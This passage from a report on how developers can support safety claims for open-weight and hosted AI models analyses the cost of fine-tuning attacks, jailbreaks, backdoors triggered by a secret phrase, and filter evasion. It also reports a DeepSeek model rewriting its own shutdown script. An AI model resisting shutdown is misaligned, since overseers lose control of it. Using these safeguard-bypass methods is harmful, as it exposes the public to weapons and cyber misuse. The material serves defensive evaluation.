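The attack on the seven-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance*, which took about 17 hours for 10,000 steps, gives a realistic speed of 0.0017 hours (about six seconds) per step. With two processors at the same assumed $4 an hour each, the computing for one run of 5,000 steps would cost

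5,000 × 0.0017 × 2 × $4 = $68

Attackers may need several runs, because an attack can fail by chance or with the wrong settings. The table includes 40 runs because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack.

| Steps the defence withstands | One run | Five runs | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $7 | $34 | $272 |
| 5,000 | $68 | $340 | $2,720 |
| 50,000 | $680 | $3,400 | $27,200 |

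Larger models need more computation per step, so these figures apply only to models of about this size. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Data and labour can easily cost more than computing. An attacker can remove refusals using free public data, as Zloczower and colleagues did. If a programmer also spends 16 hours on the job at $100 an hour, one run of 5,000 steps costs $1,668, of which only $68 is for computing. A defence that doubled the number of steps would add only 4% to the total.

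To restore missing knowledge, the attacker also needs specialised text. If that text cost $20,000, in line with the estimate by O'Brien and colleagues, doubling the number of training steps would add about 0.3% to the total cost of the attack. The number of steps therefore measures what may be the cheapest part of the attack. A defence that forced attackers to find rare data or hire an expert would be worth far more than one that made them wait overnight, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle data is.

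### Does a higher cost deter anyone?

Few defenders promise complete protection. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance "raises the initial costs for adversaries" but "can eventually be circumvented", and that it should supplement other measures. Casper and colleagues likewise say that defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

This is a reasonable aim, since some attackers would give up if their first method failed. Qi and colleagues compare limited claims of this kind to the ratings on safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find the rating useful even though they understand that the safe can still be broken into.

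The deterrent is weaker for open weights than for safes. A burglar has to open each safe separately and might be caught in the act, whereas someone attacking a downloaded model can work in private for months. If one attacker succeeds and publishes the result, no one else has to repeat the work.

The extra cost also matters only if the attacker has no cheaper option. If a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning from $7 to $68 but abliteration still works for a few dollars, the attacker's cost hasn't changed. The same is true if an equally capable model without the defence is available to download.

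Defences may be more useful against accidental loss of safeguards than against deliberate attacks. A business that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't trying to remove its refusals and won't search for settings that remove them. The TAR paper reports that fine-tuning two of its models on economics texts raised their economics scores by about four to five points without restoring much hazardous knowledge. It also warns that customers whose data happened to include restricted material could end up with a worse model.

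### What a resistance claim must name

A claim that a model "resists tampering" needs the same parts as any other testable claim, along with several that the retests have shown to matter:

- **What survives:** refusals or missing knowledge, with the test, the question format and the score that would count as failure.
- **Permitted attacks:** whether testers could fine-tune the model, edit its weights, change its internal activity and write the start of its answers. If the claim leaves one out, readers should assume that it works.
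- **Budget:** the total in dollars, along with the steps, examples per step, number of runs, data and hours of skilled work.
- **Worst result:** the most harmful model that any run produced, and whether harmfulness was still rising when the testers stopped.
- **Usefulness:** scores on a wide range of ordinary tasks before and after the attack, beside those of an undefended model that went through the same attack.
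- **Testers:** who ran the attacks, and whether they knew how the defence worked and designed attacks against it.

With invented figures, such a claim might read:

> An outside team that knew how our defence works spent $50,000 on computing, data and labour trying to restore version 3.1's knowledge of virology. The team could change the weights in any way and use any prompt. Its best result in 300 runs was 30% on a test where guessing scores 25% and an undefended copy scores 70%. The defence lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks by two points. We will repeat the test by 1 June, or sooner if someone publishes a stronger attack.

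None of the defences in these retests has enough evidence to support a claim that broad. A developer using one of them could more plausibly claim that ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to remove the model's refusals by accident, and name the kinds of fine-tuning it had tested.

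## Claiming that a release adds little to existing risk

Even if a model has a dangerous ability and strangers can strip its safeguards for a few hundred dollars, its developer may argue that publishing the weights does little harm because attackers can already get much the same help elsewhere. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Stripping the safeguards doesn't refute the claim, as long as the developer assumed from the start that someone would do it.

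The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took this approach in a July 2024 report on open-weight models. It assessed the risks and benefits these models add beyond those of closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to keep monitoring them. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025, between existing open models and a version of gpt-oss that it had trained as an attacker might.

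### Choosing a baseline

Written as an equation, the claim is that this difference is small:

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

Risk here means expected harm per year. To support the claim that a release adds little risk, a developer has to choose a baseline for the world without the release, measure how much the new model changes it, and show that the change is small for the attackers who matter.

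Whether a release seems to add little to existing risk can depend on the baseline. Forkast reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the British and American browser-flaw test, and that score looks very different depending on which of three baselines it is compared with.

| Baseline | Score | What Kimi K3 seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, until then the best open model for hacking | 24% | 8 points |
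| Leading American models with safeguards off | 76% | Nothing; it trails by 44 points |
| The same American models, if their safeguards blocked every attempt | 0% | 32 points |

A developer who argues that stronger models are already on sale is using the second baseline. But an ordinary criminal can't buy those models with their safeguards off, so the third baseline is closer to that person's situation. Because no safeguards block everything, the true figure for such an attacker is somewhat below 32 points. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. That was a fair description of the product but would be a poor safety argument, because the two closed models come with filters and account checks that a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 lacks.

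The best baseline is the help a particular attacker could get without the release. For most criminals, that is the best existing open model with its safety training stripped, plus whatever help they can get from a hosted one. A government agency with its own models and specialists may gain nothing from the release. Averaging over all attackers can hide a large effect on one group. Suppose a national agency attempts 20 attacks a year and the release doesn't change its success rate, while criminals attempt 1,000 and their success rate rises from 1% to 2%. Although that is an increase of only one percentage point, it means ten more successful attacks a year.

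Measuring the difference is harder than it looks, because a small test can easily miss it. If two models each solve a share p of n pass-or-fail tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 · √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 41 tasks and scores near 30%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points would take about 650 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks narrows the margin, since a hard task is usually hard for both. Even so, a developer that reports "no significant difference" from a short test has shown very little, and has an incentive to keep the test short. It should instead report the largest difference that is plausible given the results.

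Testers also have to strip safety training from the new model as carefully as from the old one, or they will underestimate the risk it adds. Price matters too, because a model that is no more capable but much cheaper lets an attacker try more often.

### Moonshot's and DeepSeek's release rules

Two Chinese developers have adopted rules based on marginal risk for deciding which weights to publish. Moonshot announced its rule in October 2026 along with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In a statement quoted by AsiaOne, it said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". "Absolute" probably means that the frontier includes closed models. If so, Moonshot could publish a model far better at hacking than any other open model and still follow its rule.

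DeepSeek's policy, a 12-page document that appeared on its website on 3 December, is more detailed. The fullest account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. DeepSeek assesses each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and a reference set of frontier models, and places the model in one of three tiers.

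| The model's position in a risk area | Moonshot's rule (hacking only) | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below the best open model | Can publish | L1: can publish after the usual assessment |
| Level with or above the best open model, but below the frontier | Can publish | L2: can publish if it meets extra conditions |
| Level with the frontier | Can publish | L3: can publish only with a documented safety margin |
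| Beyond the frontier | Aims not to publish | L3: the same condition |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best available at one dangerous task.

An L2 model needs a "red-line analysis" of how close it comes to causing unacceptable harm. According to 程, DeepSeek must also add safeguards, prioritizing those that still work after release, test the model without guardrails, consider a staged release, and get explicit approval from its ethics committee. For an L3 model, the analysis must show a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and DeepSeek must record that margin internally. So for L3 models, showing that other models are just as dangerous is no longer enough. The Chinese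 news site Guancha (观察者网) reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that would enable it.

The guardrail-free test removes the filters on DeepSeek's servers, which can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. But the model's trained refusals stay in place unless DeepSeek strips them too, so the test may still underestimate what someone with the weights could do.

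Moonshot's rule is easier to state but covers only hacking, and it would permit an open model that equals the best closed one. DeepSeek's policy covers more harms and is stricter in most cases, though it could allow a model beyond the frontier if DeepSeek judged the margin large enough. For example, Kimi K3 beat the best open model on browser flaws but trailed the closed ones, so Moonshot's rule would have allowed its release without further conditions, while DeepSeek's policy would have put it in L2 for cyberattacks.

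Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to place. On Moonshot's own exploit test, it scored slightly below an open DeepSeek model, which would suggest L1. On the British institute's simulated networks, it matched Claude Mythos 5, which would suggest L3 if Mythos counts as the frontier. If the frontier is GPT-6 Astra, which completed a network that Kimi and Mythos both failed to complete, the tier is L2. A developer that can choose the tests and the reference models can therefore strongly influence the tier, even if it follows the policy exactly.

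Outsiders would struggle to check the choice. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The policy does require each model card to summarise the test results and give the reasons for the release, and it separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Writing in the business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

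The policy's status is also in some doubt. On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, though readers had saved copies. Until DeepSeek restores it or explains the removal, anyone who relies on the policy in a safety claim should treat it as a statement of intent. Other companies are moving in the same direction. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to reduce their advanced models' hacking abilities because of the risks of open release.

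### How far open models trail closed ones

If the frontier is part of a release rule, it helps to know how close open models are to it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models performed about as well at hacking as frontier closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

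AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and also had the models attack simulated networks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones requiring ten years' experience in security. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
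| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated company network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model can get stuck for lack of either hacking skill or persistence over a long job. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at the expert level, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the most skilled work. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The results don't apply to biology or any other field.

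Closed models had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, with the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The institute warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. At least one has come close. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi's weights by 4 November, about five months after Claude Mythos 5 was released, so the lag on that test was still within the July range.

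The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model without safeguards. If a software company needed a month to find a flaw and another to write the patch, its customers would have two to five months to install it. A well-run bank might install it in time, but a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated for years probably wouldn't. Criminals who get past a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for the open one, which leaves defenders even less time.

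The length of the window depends partly on what open developers choose to publish. Moonshot's rule would allow an open release that equalled the best closed model, which would leave no window. Under DeepSeek's L3 condition, the company would at least have to argue that such a release was safe on other grounds.

Cost may matter as much as the lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4-Pro ($12.50 versus $0.28). These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Still, an attacker who needs many attempts might prefer a slightly weaker model at a small fraction of the price, and a claim based only on success rates would not account for that.

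### Permanent copies and small steps

Nobody can recall published weights, so underestimating the risk a release adds is a mistake that can't be undone. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually pulled the model, but copies kept circulating.

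A developer who is unsure how much risk a release adds therefore has reason to wait, and waiting also allows time for better tests. However, the marginal risk of an old release tends to shrink as attackers move on to better models. A 2023 model stripped of its safety training adds very little risk today, but this is reassuring only if the newer models would have been released anyway.

Developers often assume that a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. If the rival is certain to do so in two months, a release today adds only two months of extra exposure. This argument can be correct, but the rival can make it too. Each company may then publish because it expects the other to. The risk would then arrive sooner than if both had waited, and neither company would consider itself responsible for it.

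Small additions also compound. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total increase is

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

| Releases | Total increase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 165% |

Ten different companies could make the ten releases, and each could truthfully say it had added only 5%. The problem is that the baseline rises after each release. DeepSeek's tiers have this weakness, because L1 compares a model with the strongest open model at the time. One reckless release by anyone raises the level below which DeepSeek can publish under its usual procedures. According to 程, DeepSeek must also record each model's cumulative contribution to risk. That could correct for the rising baseline, but it isn't clear what total would stop a release.

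A fixed baseline would make the accumulation visible. If a developer allowed itself a total increase of 20% over the open models of a given date, it could make three releases of 5% each, and the fourth would break the limit at nearly 22%. Such a claim, with invented figures, might read:

> With its safeguards removed, version 3.1 solved two percentage points more of our 650 hacking tasks than the best stripped model downloadable on 1 January. Given statistical error, the true difference could be as large as seven points. We will compare all our releases this year with the same baseline.

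This limits only one developer's contribution, so regulators or an industry body would have to add up everyone's.

The compounding example assumes that nothing else changes. Defences also improve between releases, making some attacks harder, so harm could rise by much less than 63% or even fall. A better model also doesn't help an attacker whose main obstacle is something else, such as laundering the money.

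A small gain in ability can also have a large effect within a single release. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 10.7% of the time. If each chance rises by 5%, to 84%, the attack succeeds about 17.5% of the time, an increase of 63%, because the gain compounds over ten steps. A developer who measures skills separately and finds a 5% improvement in each can't conclude that the danger has risen by only 5%.

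### The case for open release

Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to another company, which matters to a hospital with patient records or a law firm with confidential files. It can also adapt the model to its own work and pay only for computing. AISI adds that open weights give users a dependable base, because the provider can't change or withdraw the model. That permanence also makes a dangerous release hard to correct.

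Research also depends on open weights. Many of the experiments that showed how shallow refusals are, and how easily tamper-resistant training fails, required researchers to change a model's weights or inspect its internal activity. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights for some of its work. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims much more thoroughly when they have the weights.

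Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. DeepSeek likewise sees customisable defences as a complement to closed systems and a way to depend less on any single point of failure. This argument is most convincing for organisations that can't get access to the strongest closed models, or whose security work a closed model's filters would block.

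Open weights also spread power. If a few companies controlled all the capable models, they could set prices, turn away customers and decide whose software got protected first. Open models give customers an alternative. They still spread power unevenly, because only a few companies can afford to train a model with trillions of weights, and running one takes expensive hardware.

The record of harm so far gives some support to open release. Transformer wrote that DeepSeek's V3.2 model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and knew of few cases of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks. But V3.2 is much weaker than the open models of late 2026, and developers have no logs that would reveal misuse of private copies.

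A developer has to measure these benefits against the same baseline as the risks. It can't compare the risks with the latest open model and the benefits with having no model at all. If a new model adds little for attackers because similar models already exist, it probably adds little for researchers and defenders too. The two gains can differ if the new model is better at ordinary work without being better at attacks, as Moonshot intended when it removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. In that case, the developer has to measure both.

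Some defenders of open release go further and argue that restricting access doesn't address the main problem, since software has flaws whether or not a particular model is available to find them, and a would-be poisoner still needs materials and a laboratory. They want governments to focus on fixing software, controlling dangerous materials and preparing for attacks, because these measures work against every attacker, including those who never use AI.

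The argument is strong where something other than access to AI limits attackers. In the virus trial, for example, novices struggled with the laboratory work whether or not they had AI. The argument is weaker for hacking, where a capable agent can carry out most of the attack itself. Even there, the only lasting remedy is to fix the software, which takes time. Delaying the public release of the most capable weights by a few months would give defenders some of that time.

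## Claiming safety for models offered only as a service

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can claim that a dangerous request will fail even if the model would answer it. The developer controls everything between the customer and the model, and can keep improving the safeguards there after release. This claim is about the service, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy of the weights.

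### How outer safeguards work together

A well-defended service has several safeguards against misuse. A classifier, often a language model trained to recognise dangerous material, screens the prompt and can block it. The model may also refuse. If it answers, a second classifier screens the answer as it is generated and can cut it off. Slower software later scans the logs for misuse that the fast checks missed. The provider can also check who its customers are, ban those who abuse the service, and fix a weakness for every user at once.

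Suppose the first classifier, the model's refusals and the second classifier each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their mistakes were independent, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the mistakes overlap, because wording that hides a request from one classifier may hide it from the other. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends adding checks that examine different things, such as the model's hidden reasoning and its internal activity. An attacker may get a model to disguise its final answer, but the reasoning behind it may still be readable.

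Bans work over a longer period. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for businesses that build on its models, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. A business with many users can attach an anonymous identifier to each one, so that OpenAI can block a single person instead of the whole business. The identifiers are optional, and OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked people from opening new accounts.

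How much a ban achieves depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Take a model that answers a share s = 0.3% of harmful requests, and suppose that each failed attempt has a chance b = 5% of getting the account banned. The attacker's chance of getting an answer before the ban is

s / (s + (1 − s) · b) = 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.997 × 0.05) ≈ 5.7%

An attacker who could try 1,000 times without being banned would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With bans, an attacker with ten accounts has a 44% chance, and one with 50 accounts has a 95% chance. Identity checks make bans more effective because they make each new account harder to get.

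### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model could help people make weapons. It therefore needed a safety claim that didn't rest on the model lacking this ability or on refusals alone. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" as part of a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

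Experts told Anthropic that making such weapons is a long and failure-prone process, so someone relying on AI would need its help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards on many different questions, rather than on stopping people from extracting single, widely available facts. It also gave less weight to jailbreaks that badly damage the quality of the model's answers, since those are unlikely to help anyone much.

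If each use of a working jailbreak carries a 5% chance of detection and a ban, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting one answer but only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 answers from one account. Safeguards that are strong against a project that takes months can therefore be nearly useless against a single dangerous question.

The main barrier was a pair of classifiers, one on prompts and one on answers. To build them, Anthropic described three kinds of use: prohibited, possibly legitimate but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. It generated artificial examples of each kind and trained language models to block prohibited uses while allowing permitted ones. Anthropic expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs.

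Other measures were meant to find the attacks that got through. Slower monitoring software reviewed past conversations more accurately than the live classifiers, though too late to stop an answer. Anthropic paid outsiders for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. When it learned of one, it aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. One way to do this is to have a language model write many variations of the attack and then train a classifier on them. In Anthropic's research, this greatly reduced the success of similar attacks but was less effective against different ones.

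Legitimate scientists sometimes need answers that the classifiers would block, so Anthropic could exempt organisations from some of the blocking after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. It kept monitoring the exempted organisations and could switch the classifiers back on.

Anthropic concluded that these measures met its standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But at launch the classifiers, which were the main barrier, covered only biological weapons. For the other three kinds, the claim had to depend more on the model's refusals and Anthropic's older protections.

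The safeguards were also imperfect where they applied. Anthropic's testing and its rewards programme found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it said it had found remedies. Later that year, the non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of both Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, including for weapons of mass destruction, and had worked with the two companies to reduce the risk. A claim that Anthropic would look for breaks and repair them is therefore more credible than a claim that nobody could break the safeguards, which would have been false. No developer could promise such repairs for weights that people have already downloaded.

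Filters also have to be running on every route to the model. Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors' traffic for eleven months, starting in the month it published this claim. A provider should therefore list all the routes, including those used by its own staff, contractors and cloud partners, and check that the filters work on each.

A provider that promises to repair jailbreaks quickly needs a way to decide which to repair first. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A provider could then promise a repair time for each grade, and outsiders could check whether it kept the promise.

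### What it cost to break four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of safeguards on four leading hosted models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and made 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced tester built another 500 by hand. The team tried these on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks, dropping combinations that did badly in early rounds. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in one subject area.

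| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost estimate is, in simplified form,

cost ≈ c / q

where c is the cost of testing one combination and q is the share of combinations that work. For Grok 4.5, 63 out of 1,000 worked, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average, at a little under $4 each. The full calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.

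The tests used the same attacks and requests for every model, but some settings differed. The researchers first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning and the other two with high reasoning. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so this difference can't explain why the first two did better.

The zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks. With no successes in 1,000 random tries, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks might remain among them. The test also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. These methods take more resources but can be particularly effective against strong safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6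 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. These errors are too small to explain the gap between 63 jailbreaks and none.

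### Why cost is more useful than a refusal rate

Without jailbreaks, all the models refused almost every request about chemical weapons and explosives. They would have seemed about equally safe based on refusal rates alone, but the cost of jailbreaking them differed by a factor of more than 100.

A developer can also compare the cost of an attack with the budget of the attacker named in its safety claim. FAR.AI's estimate only shows that this kind of attack costs more than $14,000 for the two stronger models. That supports a claim of safety against someone who spends a few thousand dollars on it, but not against someone with $30,000. To claim safety against the second attacker, a developer would have to pay for a larger test.

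A provider should give a separate jailbreak cost for each kind of harm, because a single figure can hide differences between them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 cost only $24. Ten of the expert's combinations had worked for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none did on 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more.

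The estimate of what it costs to break a model also has to be current. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says that safeguards have improved because companies invested specifically in them, for example in separate classifiers, and that more capable models don't become more secure by themselves. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would break a model's chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to break Astra's safeguards and 18 to break Neon's. Multiplying those numbers by the cost of an attempt would give a rough cost of breaking each model's safeguards.

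Refusal rates are still useful because a provider could make its model very expensive to break by blocking half of all chemistry questions, many of them harmless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and includes a test with common jailbreak techniques. The index is useful to a business choosing a product, but a security claim also needs an estimate of how much it would cost to break the model.

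Even an accurate estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak applies only to the first person who finds it. Once that person shares it, others can use it for free until the provider fixes the weakness. A provider should therefore report the repair time as well as the cost, because a service that costs $5,000 to break and takes a day to fix may be safer than one that costs $14,000 to break and stays broken for a month.

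### Customers who can change the model

A fine-tuning service weakens these claims because it lets customers alter the model behind the filters. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how easily this could happen in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, then gave it 330 harmful instructions and counted the answers that received the maximum harmfulness score.

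| Training examples | Most harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The attack with ten examples cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's checks on training data at the time didn't stop it.

The last two rows matter more for most businesses because those customers could weaken the model's safety without intending any harm. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a safe model into a tutor for high school students. The company may trust the original model's safety training and never notice that training the model on its own lessons has weakened it.

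Providers then began to screen training data more carefully, but FAR.AI got past the screening in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on data that included harmful examples and jailbreak wording. OpenAI screened the data, as did Amazon, which hosted the fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but Google's Vertex AI service did not. After the attack, the models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness. Each job cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. The team checked four OpenAI models for lost ability, and three kept about the same general knowledge.

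These were the most powerful models that the companies then let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1. Newer models have since overtaken them, but the cause of the failure is still relevant. The providers had screened the fine-tuning data and then relied on the fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, says that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks used.

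### What providers now offer and screen

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, ending in January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the platform closed to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI told customers by email it was doing this because its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure.

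Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running after the platform closes. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its guide. Some of the underlying models can also still be fine-tuned elsewhere. Microsoft announced on its blog that it had extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

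Microsoft checks customers' training jobs twice. Before training, software looks for harmful content in the examples and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

Screening also causes trouble for honest customers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that the company rejected training files that contained nothing forbidden. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests after training on data that had passed before. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent this. Such complaints give providers a commercial reason to loosen the checks, though they don't show how often the checks go wrong.

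### What each defence can do

Vetting customers makes it harder for a banned attacker to come back and gives the provider someone to hold responsible. It doesn't prevent an honest company from unknowingly weakening a model's refusals, and it fails if an attacker takes over a vetted customer's account.

Screening training data stops crude attacks if the screen is good enough. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. But neither flagged a set of ten examples that contained no openly harmful text, and training on those raised the rate of the most harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. No screen can reasonably reject a set like Alpaca, because its examples are harmless.

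The provider can also add examples of refusals to the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the Alpaca dataset, the best mixture cut it from 31.8% to 19.7%. Both reduced rates are still far worse than the original model's.

Testing the model after fine-tuning is the best way to catch accidental damage, because it measures the result instead of guessing from the data. But a model that passes once might fail the next time if safety results change when testers repeat the test or alter minor details of training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) looked for such changes in 150 fine-tuned versions of two models.

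A deliberate attacker can also train a model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test questions without the phrase and 63.3% with it. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would probably approve the model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the training data can also look innocent, so both kinds of check Microsoft uses could miss such an attack.

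Keeping the outer filters on the altered model is a more dependable defence, because a filter can block a dangerous answer regardless of why the model gave it. *MetaDefense* (2025) tested special training combined with provider-run checks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. One check ran before the model answered, and another examined the answer every 16 tokens and stopped it if it became harmful. The combination substantially reduced successful attacks after malicious fine-tuning, and the model stayed accurate on its ordinary task.

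But a customer can also train a model to get round a filter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that disguised harmful content to defeat a combination of data screening, extra safety examples, testing after training and a filter on answers. A filter that works on the original model may therefore fail on a customised version, so the provider has to test it against models trained to evade it. Checks on the model's internal activity need the same testing, because fine-tuning changes that activity.

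### Wording that a provider can defend

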